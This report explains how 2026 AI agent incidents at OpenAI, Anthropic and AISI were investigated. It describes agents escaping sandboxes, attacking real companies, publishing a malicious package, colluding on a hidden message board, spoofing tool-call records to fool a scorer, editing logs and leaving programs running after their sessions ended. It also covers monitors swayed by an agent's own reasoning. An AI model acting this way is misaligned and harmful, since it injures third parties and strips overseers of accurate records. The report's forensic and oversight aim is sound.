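# Investigating AI agent incidents with models related to the agents under investigation

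## The incidents of 2026 and why models had to read the records

An AI agent incident is an event in which an AI system, working on a task with little human direction, does something that its operators never authorised and that harms other people or puts them at risk. Investigators use stored records to work out what the system did, in what order, and why. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, all had to do this in the summer of 2026, after agents in cybersecurity tests attacked real companies and people. The records were far too long for people to read, so language models did most of the reading, and these models were often closely related to the ones under investigation. In the OpenAI case, outside reviewers relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

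### Agents and their records

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop with tools. Given a task, the model writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a request for an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write more reasoning and the next request. Each request and its result together are a tool call. The loop can run for hours with nobody directing the individual steps. The transcript is the stored record of the whole run, including the instructions.

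Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic had told its model Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The model found setup instructions naming a Python package that did not exist, and saw that it could publish a malicious package under that name. In its chain of thought it noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then concluded that the internet it was using was fake. Its tool calls show that it searched for a phone number, got a free email address, created an account on PyPI (the public registry for Python software) and uploaded the package. An investigator who saw only the tool calls would not know that Mythos 5 had considered the objection before acting.

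A chain of thought may leave out much of what drives a model. In July, Anthropic largely took Mythos 5's statements about a simulation at face value. Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements about them.

Every agent runs on a model, and the model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text, then post-trains it. OpenAI notes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that much of a model's behaviour takes shape during post-training. A developer can make several models from one base. Models that share a base, or much of their training, form a model family.

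One set of weights can also run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own instructions and transcript. A suspect agent is one whose conduct is under investigation, and the term implies no finding of guilt or intent. An investigator model searches, classifies, summarises or judges the records. When the same model fills both roles, the investigator has the same learned tendencies as the suspect but no memory of the suspect's run.

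### Three sets of incidents

The largest incident came out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it in July. The incident involved an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public but ran here with reduced safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment with no open route to the internet or to other agents. Many had a task that was probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

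The agents could communicate because they all fetched software packages from the same internal service, Artifactory. On 8 July some of them worked out that they could leave notes there by creating folders whose names carried a message. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest count of what happened next. It was written by two staff of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They were mostly looking for a general way to trick the automated scorer into passing impossible tasks. Some expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and learned to falsify tool calls in them.

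The agents used a flaw in Artifactory to get past the network controls and onto the internet, where they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for clues there about how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR estimated that roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it, and publicly disclosed the connection the next day.

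That announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret data. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the exercises, the models had internet access even though they were told in their prompts that they had none. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 uploaded the PyPI package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.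 In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done.

AISI's case began with an alert on 28 July about data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI had been running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with seven models on two simulated networks, and had deliberately left internet access on. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces Mythos 5's actions to nine of that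 model's 43 runs. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

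AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits, so how far this was an alignment failure depends partly on what limits the agents had. OpenAI points out that the task prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but gave no explicit rules for using the open internet.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also refers in its introduction to an August Reuters story about a Meta model that reportedly hacked another company during testing. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 each appear in two of the three sets of cases, so an investigator who wanted the records read by a capable model that had not been involved in any of the cases had two fewer to choose from.

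### Why people could not read it all

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, left 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If a person needed ten minutes for each, reviewing them would take about 1.5 million hours, or some 770 working years of 2,000 hours. Reviewing all 481 million would take around 40,000 working years.

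Ten minutes is also an optimistic estimate. The runs behind Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. METR's team of three had six days on OpenAI's premises. Its collection was much smaller, about 1,300 transcripts, but most were very long, often many millions of tokens each. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even if every transcript had stopped at a million tokens, one person would have needed about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them all, and transcripts full of code and error messages take longer to read than ordinary English.

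Reading a sample of transcripts works well enough for some questions, such as what share of agents showed interest in tampering with their logs, but it fails when the thing to find is rare. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs. A person who spent a working year reading transcripts chosen at random from the 9.2 million would get through 12,000 and have about a one in 110 chance of coming across any of the seven.

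Keyword searches are quick, and investigators ran many of them, but they only locate passages. Most transcripts that contain a web address contain no attack, and identifying the ones that do means following what the agent was trying to do over a long stretch of commands and outputs. Investigators used models for this work. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts. OpenAI searched the chains of thought, actions and outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. Even AISI, whose incident was small enough for experts to examine closely, combined automated scanning with manual analysis, then scanned about 40,000 older transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At ten minutes per transcript, one person working full time would have needed more than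 three years to read them.

METR believes a similar investigation without AI help would have been completely infeasible in the time it had. It used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and the models produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself difficult to get through. The reviewers checked what they could by hand and say they deferred to the models to a substantial extent on the rest. An error in a model's reading could therefore end up in the findings, so it matters what kind of model does the reading.

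### Degrees of relatedness

"The same model" and "a different model" are too coarse for this purpose. A suspect and an investigator can stand in at least five relations, from nearest to furthest:

- They have the same weights. GPT-5.6 Sol was in this position whenever METR had it read one of the more than a hundred GPT-5.6 Sol transcripts in the collection. Instructions and safeguards may differ between the two runs, but the trained model is identical.
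- They belong to the same family but had different later training. OpenAI gives an example from the edge of its own incident: the model that regained administrator access to Artifactory on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, the company's next model, with different post-training.
- They come from the same developer without a common base. Such models may still have much of their training data in common, and the same company's methods for rewarding good answers.
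- One learned from the other's outputs. Developers can use text from one model to train another, and habits may travel with the text even where no weights do. METR raises this possibility for OpenAI's research model, which might have generated training data for the company's commercial models; the question was outside the scope of its review.
- They come from different developers. Even then both have probably learned from much of the same public text.

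It can be difficult for outsiders to place a real pair of models on this scale. The most important pair in the OpenAI case was GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model whose records it read. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale, and METR notes that the company redacted some of the context about how the research model was trained. From this, an outsider can tell only that the two models share a developer, not whether they are more closely related. Product names do not help much. iTnews calls Fable 5 the sibling of Mythos 5 and says they differ in their safety classifiers, which does not show whether their weights also differ.

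### Four ways an investigator model could fail

Some investigators' errors have no obvious connection with how closely they are related to the agents they investigate. One of METR's analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An investigator could also share blind spots with the agent under investigation, be persuaded by that agent's reasoning, be lenient towards text like its own, or deliberately conceal what it finds. These four failures have different causes, and choosing a more distantly related model would not fix them all. Researchers have observed persuasion and have seen several models make the same mistaken inferences, but leniency caused by likeness and deliberate concealment by an investigator remain possibilities.

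A shared blind spot is a mistake that suspect and investigator both make because both learned to make it. The best evidence of one comes from AISI's follow-up study of the GitHub attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, gave several models an edited summary of the run and asked them about the maintainer whom Mythos 5 had targeted, a task similar to an investigator model's. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every model tested, including OpenAI's, gave some invalid justification when asked whether the maintainer was real, though Mythos 5 did so most often. Using an investigator model from another developer may therefore reduce this risk, but the study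 gives no reason to think it removes it.

A model with the same weights as the suspect agent does not necessarily make the same misreading. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single tool outputs from the PyPI incident without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely than the suspect agent to recognise that a system was real. At least part of the error seems to have come from the agent's task and accumulated reasoning.

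The investigator also reads that reasoning, because it is in the transcript. Persuasion happens when the investigator accepts the suspect's account of events in place of the evidence. Because it works through the text, it could in principle affect an investigator from any model family. Anthropic found a clear case when it tested new monitors (models that flag agent activity that looks harmful) on its own incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the suspect's reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. METR saw something similar in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

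A model might judge a plan more kindly, or find an excuse more natural, simply because the wording resembles what it would have written, even if no argument has persuaded it. If so, the effect should be weaker in less closely related models, but reappear in one that had learned from the suspect's outputs. METR worries that its summaries present an overly charitable picture of the agents' deception, which could equally be explained by this leniency or by the agents' arguments persuading the investigating model. Because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, its experience cannot show whether an unrelated model would have been stricter.

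An investigator that deliberately conceals something would find the right answer and then omit it or write a summary designed to mislead, whereas in the other three cases it gets the answer wrong. METR had specific reasons to take this possibility seriously, because GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading hundreds of transcripts about that cooperation might make further collusion more likely. The reviewers did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have caught it if it had.

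## Preserving the records and finding what is missing

An investigator model can read only the records that somebody saved and included in the investigation. Some records of an agent incident disappear when a machine shuts down, and others sit in storage for months while nobody searches them. The 2026 investigations had gaps of both kinds, and one gap hid an entire incident.

### What to save, and in what order

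Investigators of computer break-ins collect the most perishable evidence first. RFC 3227, a 2002 guideline from the Internet Engineering Task Force, calls this the order of volatility. It starts with a machine's memory and running programs, moves on to temporary files and discs, and leaves backups until last. SP 800-86, a 2006 guide to computer forensics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), likewise puts volatile data ahead of data that survives a shutdown. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is broader and treats incident response as part of how an organisation manages security risk. For AI agents, much of the work has to happen before an incident, because several of the records below will exist only if somebody switched on the logging before the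 run began.

RFC 3227 and SP 800-86 both predate agents built on language models. Adapted to them, the order is roughly this:

1. Running containers and their memory. A container is a walled-off environment in which an agent's commands run. Its memory holds the programs in progress, open network connections and unlocked keys, all of which vanish when it stops. Some of the programs may outlive the agent that started them: METR found that agents in the OpenAI case had set up "trip-wires", small programs that reported back to the message board after the agent had handed in its answer and finished.
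2. Storage on services that the agents shared. Artifactory held the message board, so it also held the most direct record of what the agents told one another. Agents had also put files in a stranger's account on an outside storage service and in public Hugging Face datasets. The owners of such places will delete the files once they notice them, so investigators need to ask for copies quickly. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour.
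3. Network and host logs. These record which addresses a machine contacted and what ran on it, and many systems overwrite them after a set period. Copies belong on a system for which the agents have no credentials. On 19 July agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets store, among them sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool.
4. Transcripts, with the raw chain of thought. A laboratory usually keeps these longer than container memory, but it may delete them on a schedule or keep only a summary of the reasoning. Somebody has to suspend the deletion schedule.
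5. Prompts and test configuration. Responders change these while fixing the problem. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed a shared password from new research workloads, blocked vulnerable addresses and restricted the requests that agents could make. Anyone wanting to repeat a June test as it stood in June would need the old settings. The intended settings are not enough either, since Anthropic's prompts stated that there was no internet access when there was.
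6. The model weights, with the means to run them. Weights are files on disc and do not evaporate, but laboratories produce many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and may discard them. Investigators need the exact checkpoint, the software that ran it in a loop, its tool definitions and its sampling settings, which control how much chance enters into the choice of each word.

Several teams can work through this list at once. The order matters when they cannot, or when saving one item would destroy another.

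### Chain of custody

Chain of custody is the written record of who collected a piece of evidence, when and from where, who has held it since, and what each holder did with it. Investigators normally compute a cryptographic hash of each file as they collect it. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Investigators store the hashes separately, keep the originals secure and work on copies. Anyone can later recompute a file's hash and compare it with the stored one to confirm that the file is the one collected.

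Investigator models need the same evidence controls as human staff. They should get read-only copies, and the custody record should name the exact model, its instructions and the files it opened. A model that can write to the evidence folder could accidentally damage a transcript, and nobody would know without a hash of the original to check it against.

A hash can show that a file has not changed since collection, but not that it was unaltered before then. On 20 July, OpenAI collected the copy of the message board that METR analysed. Agents had gained administrator rights on Artifactory on 13 July and again on 19 July, which would have made it fairly easy for them to delete or edit messages. In the transcripts METR had, agents sometimes tried to do this, but none succeeded. METR had no transcripts from 19 July, so it could not rule out changes made that day. Regular copies of the board,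 sent to a separate system from 8 July, would have let METR compare versions.

### Stopping the agents without losing the evidence

Stopping an agent limits the harm but may wipe its container's memory. Letting it run preserves the memory for the moment but gives the agent time to do more damage and overwrite its earlier traces. OpenAI faced this choice three times in just over three weeks.

On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach further into the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had obtained administrator rights on Artifactory the day before, and on 29 June they ran their own plugins on it for the first time. They carried on until their activity brought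 the service down late on 4 July.

Security teams sometimes leave a human intruder alone for a while to learn how far the break-in extends before the intruder realises they have been noticed. OpenAI does not give this reason for letting the run continue, and the argument is weaker for AI agents. Their transcripts already record much of their reasoning, and a laboratory that has saved the weights and settings can continue a stopped run in an isolated copy of the environment. Restarting a run this way works less well when hundreds of agents are influencing one another, because the laboratory would have to recreate the whole group. Even so, it is hard to see what OpenAI learned from another week of live activity that would justify the risk.

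The outage led responders to the unauthorised accounts and plugins. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, which is close to textbook practice. It had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours after opening the incident, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new message board on the new server. The responders of 27 June had identified the original board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered. Preserving the storage could not prevent the new board, because the people deciding whether to restart did not know what the storage contained.

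The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, took control of the machine running an Artifactory container and created a new administrator account. OpenAI's list of key events also includes a clean-up at 17:11, which deleted storage volumes and pods (groups of containers that run together) that agents had created. It is unclear from the entry whether responders or agents carried out the clean-up, and investigators would need the cluster's own audit log to find out. If agents did it, they may have destroyed evidence.

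In the early hours of 20 July, the responders terminated six pods, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. Terminating a pod loses whatever was in its memory, but disabling a repository can leave its contents for investigators. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the compromised machines and began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. Its report does not mention copying the machines' memory or disks beforehand.

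It does describe a controlled process for preserving the files in the outside storage account before removing them, which proved useful the same day. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the saved files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and that it had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation. If OpenAI had deleted the files without saving them, it might have taken longer to learn that its agents were the attackers.

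Evidence can also be dangerous if it is left in place. Earlier agents had left a signing key and forgery code in a publicly readable part of the Artifactory cache, and on 19 July another group of agents used them to regain administrator rights. Investigators have to copy such files somewhere the agents cannot reach and then remove the originals.

In most agent incidents, it would be better to cut the network connections, freeze the containers, and copy their memory and discs before shutting them down. Operating systems can suspend every program in a container without ending it, and a suspended agent can do no further harm. If copying tens of thousands of containers is impractical, as it may be, responders could copy the ones that touched the affected service and a random sample of the rest. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe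 alert is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert. That would contain the incident, but it would also destroy some of the evidence unless the system copied the containers first.

By 23 July OpenAI had reports that all workloads using the research model's family had shut down, and it locked the weights away. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling a little traffic. With a complete list of checkpoints and where each was running, OpenAI would probably have found that one sooner.

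The research model's weights survived in encrypted storage, but METR could not query the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out one of the best ways to find out why the agents acted as they did. Anthropic, by contrast, reran its models from chosen points in the incident transcripts. Keeping a working copy on an isolated machine, for investigators only, would address most of the security concern while still letting them query the model.

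### Counting the runs

The simplest way to check for missing transcripts is to compare them with a list of runs kept by a different system. The scheduler, which launches the runs, can record each run's identifier, model, task and start time before the agent acts. That list should be stored where the agents cannot reach it and separately from the transcripts, so that a single fault or deletion cannot affect both. Billing records provide another count of runs, because they account for the computing time each run uses.

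Suppose that for one week the billing records show 10,120 runs, the scheduler 10,000 and the transcript store 9,870.

Billing shows 120 more runs than the scheduler, which suggests that something used computing time outside the scheduler. Perhaps a researcher started some runs by hand, or billing counted automatic retries as new runs, or the billing week ended in a different time zone. An agent might also have used a stolen key to start other agents. Investigators should check which account and access key incurred each extra charge, and which containers started at those times according to the machines' own logs.

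The store holds 130 fewer runs than the scheduler lists. Some runs may never have started. Others may have crashed before saving or saved their transcripts to a different folder, and a person or program may have deleted the rest. Investigators can check the exit codes (the numbers that programs return when they end), the storage service's log of writes and deletions, and the billing records, which show whether each run used any computing time.

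These differences are only totals, however, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. Investigators need to match the runs one by one. Matching might produce the following:

| Runs | Scheduler | Billing | Store |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scheduled but cancelled before starting | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduled, ran, transcript saved | 9,850 | 9,850 | 9,850 |
| Scheduled, ran, transcript missing | 110 | 110 | 0 |
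| Unscheduled, transcript saved | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscheduled, transcript missing | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,120 | 9,870 |

The totals are the same as before, but there are 160 unscheduled runs instead of the 120 that subtraction suggested, and 250 missing transcripts instead of 130. For 110 of the runs without transcripts, investigators can still get the task and the model from the scheduler. The only record of the other 140 is a bill, so investigators should start with those.

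Losing 250 of 10,120 runs, about 2.5 per cent, would hardly affect an estimate of how often agents cheat if the losses were random, but they may well not be. Agents that interfere with their own environment are more likely to crash it, so a missing transcript deserves more suspicion than a saved one picked at random. METR describes one agent whose transcript ends roughly 22 seconds after it first falsified the output of a tool call, probably because it had broken something. Later that day another agent warned its peers to stop a similar experiment. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours.

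### Gaps inside a transcript

A run can appear in the store and still be incomplete. If the recording software numbers every event, a jump from 412 to 431 means 18 events are missing. A transcript that breaks off early leaves no such jump. To detect that, the software also needs to record when the run ends, or investigators need a count from elsewhere, such as the number of requests the model's server handled. The counter should run outside the container, because otherwise it may restart with the container and give two events the same number.

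Container resets caused much of the loss in the OpenAI case. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased its recent activity from both the transcript and the model's context, but messages it had posted to the board remained. METR found an agent remarking in its chain of thought on messages it had evidently written but did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. If the recording software had sent each event to an outside store as it happened, the erased activity would have survived as a separate branch of the transcript.

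Context compaction also loses history. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the software replaces the older part with a summary. Mythos 5's PyPI run lasted 1,881 actions and had two compactions, at around actions 870 and 1,690. Anthropic later stopped copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Between the two compactions, a stretch that included the upload of the malicious package, the model almost never acknowledged that they might. Just after the second compaction, it did so in about 40 per cent of its answers. Something the new summary included or left out seems to have changed how the model described its situation. Investigators therefore need the full original text, the summary and the exact point at which the summary replaced the text. Without the summary, they might assume that the agent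 still had access to evidence that had been removed.

Wrong or missing times are harder to notice than missing text. Each machine has its own clock, and an error of a few minutes can make one agent appear to use a password before another agent found it. Investigators usually correct for this by finding events that two systems both recorded, such as a file upload that appears in the transcript and the storage log, and measuring the difference between their clocks. Because clocks drift, investigators should repeat this at several points and keep the original times alongside the corrected ones.

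The transcripts that METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated those from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by running the date command. When METR tested this method against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. One apparent case of tampering seemed to come before the message board existed. METR thinks that the estimated time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the case was not tampering.

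### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. The review covered only the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It had used AI agents to find these runs because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while gathering files for METR, Anthropic found more transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident.

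These transcripts had been in storage throughout, but the search had left them out. The omission affected the timeline as well as the number of incidents. In July Anthropic had dated the earliest incident to April, but the newly found one was from January, so the problem had gone unnoticed for at least two months longer than the company had thought.

Internet access was also an awkward basis for choosing which runs to review, because neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular had known that these exercises were connected to the internet. Their documentation was therefore an unreliable guide to which other runs might be, and network logs would have been a better one. Since all four incidents happened in exercises that Irregular had built, another check would be to list every run of every Irregular exercise, using both Irregular's and Anthropic's records, and see which were missing from the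 141,006. Anthropic instead ran a far wider search of 481 million transcripts and found no further incident of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the omission, but it is a little worrying that the company found it only because an outside organisation needed the files.

### METR's three visits

METR's reviewers first worked at OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. They started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and, late on the final day, the full set of 1.2 million board entries. In the report they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data was.

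OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the attack, such as particular vulnerabilities and Hugging Face addresses. A search like this tends to confirm what investigators already believe, because the transcripts of an agent that contributed in a way nobody had noticed would not match any of the search terms.

When the reviewers returned on 5 and 6 August, they devised a test for missing transcripts. The message board and the transcripts came from different systems, and an agent must have written every message, so the reviewers took 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the reviewers could trace only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about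 the attack. It traced 25 per cent of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent, which meant that the reviewers had been studying a minority of the relevant activity.

The disagreement over the fifteen messages shows that an untraced message may mean either that a transcript is missing or that the searcher overlooked it. The sample is also very small, and finding three of fifteen is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. The result showed that the dataset was seriously incomplete, but not how much was missing.

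For the visit of 15 and 16 August, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July, on either model, that contained the message board's address followed by "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages. The search found 1,196 transcripts, bringing METR's total to about 1,300.

METR learned from the fuller dataset that some agents had succeeded in falsifying tool calls. It also corrected a basic misunderstanding about "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board. The reviewers had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

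METR then repeated its test on 100 new messages. Its analysis agent found the exact action that produced 93 of them, traced six more to a particular agent without finding the action, and could not trace the last one. (METR's table lists seven messages in the second group, which brings the total to 101.) METR concludes that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only slightly over 90 per cent of it because many are incomplete.

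These figures seem reasonable, but a sample of 100 is too small to make them very precise. If one sampled message in 100 has no traceable author, the true share could plausibly be as high as 5 per cent. The test also samples messages rather than agents, so it was likely to include an agent that posted a thousand times but to miss one that posted once and then did something serious. Because every sampled message came from the main board, the test could not detect agents that never wrote there. METR knows that some communication took place elsewhere, including on other parts of Artifactory and through Hugging Face datasets, but believes this was a small minority.

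Many of the transcripts stop at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. The agents may have stopped then, or the recording may have stopped while they kept running. Three of the 100 sampled messages appeared on the board after the transcripts of the agents that wrote them had ended, one of them about three and a half hours later. A program the agent had left running sent that one, so at least the agent's container was still active.

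## Testing whether the records are true

A complete transcript can still be wrong about what happened. Some of the OpenAI agents deliberately put false entries into their own transcripts, so investigators had to ask whether each tool call had really taken place.

### What the agents falsified

METR found spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. In a spoofed tool call, the transcript does not show what the agent actually ran or the output it got back. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the agent entered a command that should have printed the word REAL and then paused. The transcript shows the word SPOOFTEST and no pause, followed by the agent's excited reasoning that the spoof had worked.

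The falsification became more serious within two days. On 9 July agents could only add false text before a command's real output, so a careful reader would still find the real output. At least 30 agents had done this by the end of the day, and one had also learned to falsify return codes, the numbers programs use to report whether they succeeded. Early on 11 July an agent suppressed the real output entirely. Later that morning two more agents each found a way to make the transcript show a command that had never run. From then on, an investigator could no longer assume that either the request or the result in a tool call was real.

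Two things limited the damage. The transcript recorded any output the agents could see, so although they could hide their actions, they could not hide what they learned from them. They also had to prepare each spoof with actions that do appear in the transcript. An investigator can look for the first of these preparations and treat every later tool call as unconfirmed. If an agent took 2,000 actions and made its preparations at action 500, a single trivial test message would leave 1,500 actions that need to be confirmed by other evidence.

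The agents did all this to fool an automated scorer. They had worked out how to calculate the flags, the pieces of secret data they were supposed to capture, without breaking into the target. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, and that a spoofed tool call might make the capture look legitimate. But as far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

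At least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50 per cent, but they used looser criteria that also counted some forms of tampering with the scorer. At least a dozen agents helped to develop the spoofing techniques, and nearly a hundred reproduced them.

In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about transcripts was always about the scorer, never about human readers. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but a false entry misleads a person just as much as a scorer. Some agents did write misleading descriptions where people would read them. One submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labelled it temporary network diagnostics.

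The agents mostly did not manipulate their chains of thought. METR searched every transcript for plans to do so and found none. It is not sure why, but suggests the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. This was lucky for the investigators, because the agents often stated in their reasoning that they were faking something. An agent that spoofed a tool call without mentioning it there would be much harder to catch.

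OpenAI and METR appear to disagree about whether any of this reached the real logs. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. METR found false outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. Neither report addresses the other, because they came out on the same day and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only attempts to edit entries after they were recorded. The logging software may also have correctly recorded false outputs that it received. METR gives specific examples, while OpenAI does not identify the logs it checked, so it is safer to assume that OpenAI's transcripts can contain false tool calls.

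The agents badly wanted to edit entries after the event. Many had already printed the calculated flag and were afraid that the scorer would find it. They often edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, which a different system had recorded. One agent considered writing a clean, invented transcript, hoping the scorer would read it instead of the real one. Investigators who copy files from a container could collect a forgery like this, so they should take transcripts only from the system that recorded them.

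### Hash chains

Logging software can make later edits detectable by sealing each entry as it arrives. The simplest method is a hash chain, in which the software calculates a hash for every entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. The chain begins from an agreed starting value, h₀. Since every hash depends on the one before, the last hash depends on every entry in the log.

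Suppose a log records how many megabytes left a sandbox in each of four minutes: 3, 5, 731 and 4. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, whose outputs are 64 characters long, but a simpler function can show the method. It multiplies the previous hash by 47, adds the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. With a starting value of 1, the first hash is 47 × 1 + 3 = 50, written as 050, and the second is 47 × 50 + 5 = 2,355, which is shortened to 355. An intruder later changes the third entry from 731 to 7 to hide a large transfer.

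| Entry | Original megabytes | Original hash | Altered megabytes | Recalculated hash |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3 | 050 | 3 | 050 |
| 2 | 5 | 355 | 5 | 355 |
| 3 | 731 | 416 | 7 | 692 |
| 4 | 4 | 556 | 4 | 528 |

If the intruder changes only the entry, anyone who recalculates its hash gets 692 and sees that the log has 416. If the intruder also replaces 416 with 692, the fourth hash no longer matches. If the intruder recalculates the whole chain, the log is consistent but ends in 528. Only a copy of the original final hash, 556, stored where the intruder could not reach it, would reveal the change. Such a copy is also needed to detect that the intruder has deleted the fourth entry, because the first three still form a valid chain.

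The toy function is weak because an entry of 1,731 would produce the same hashes as 731. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two entries that share a hash.

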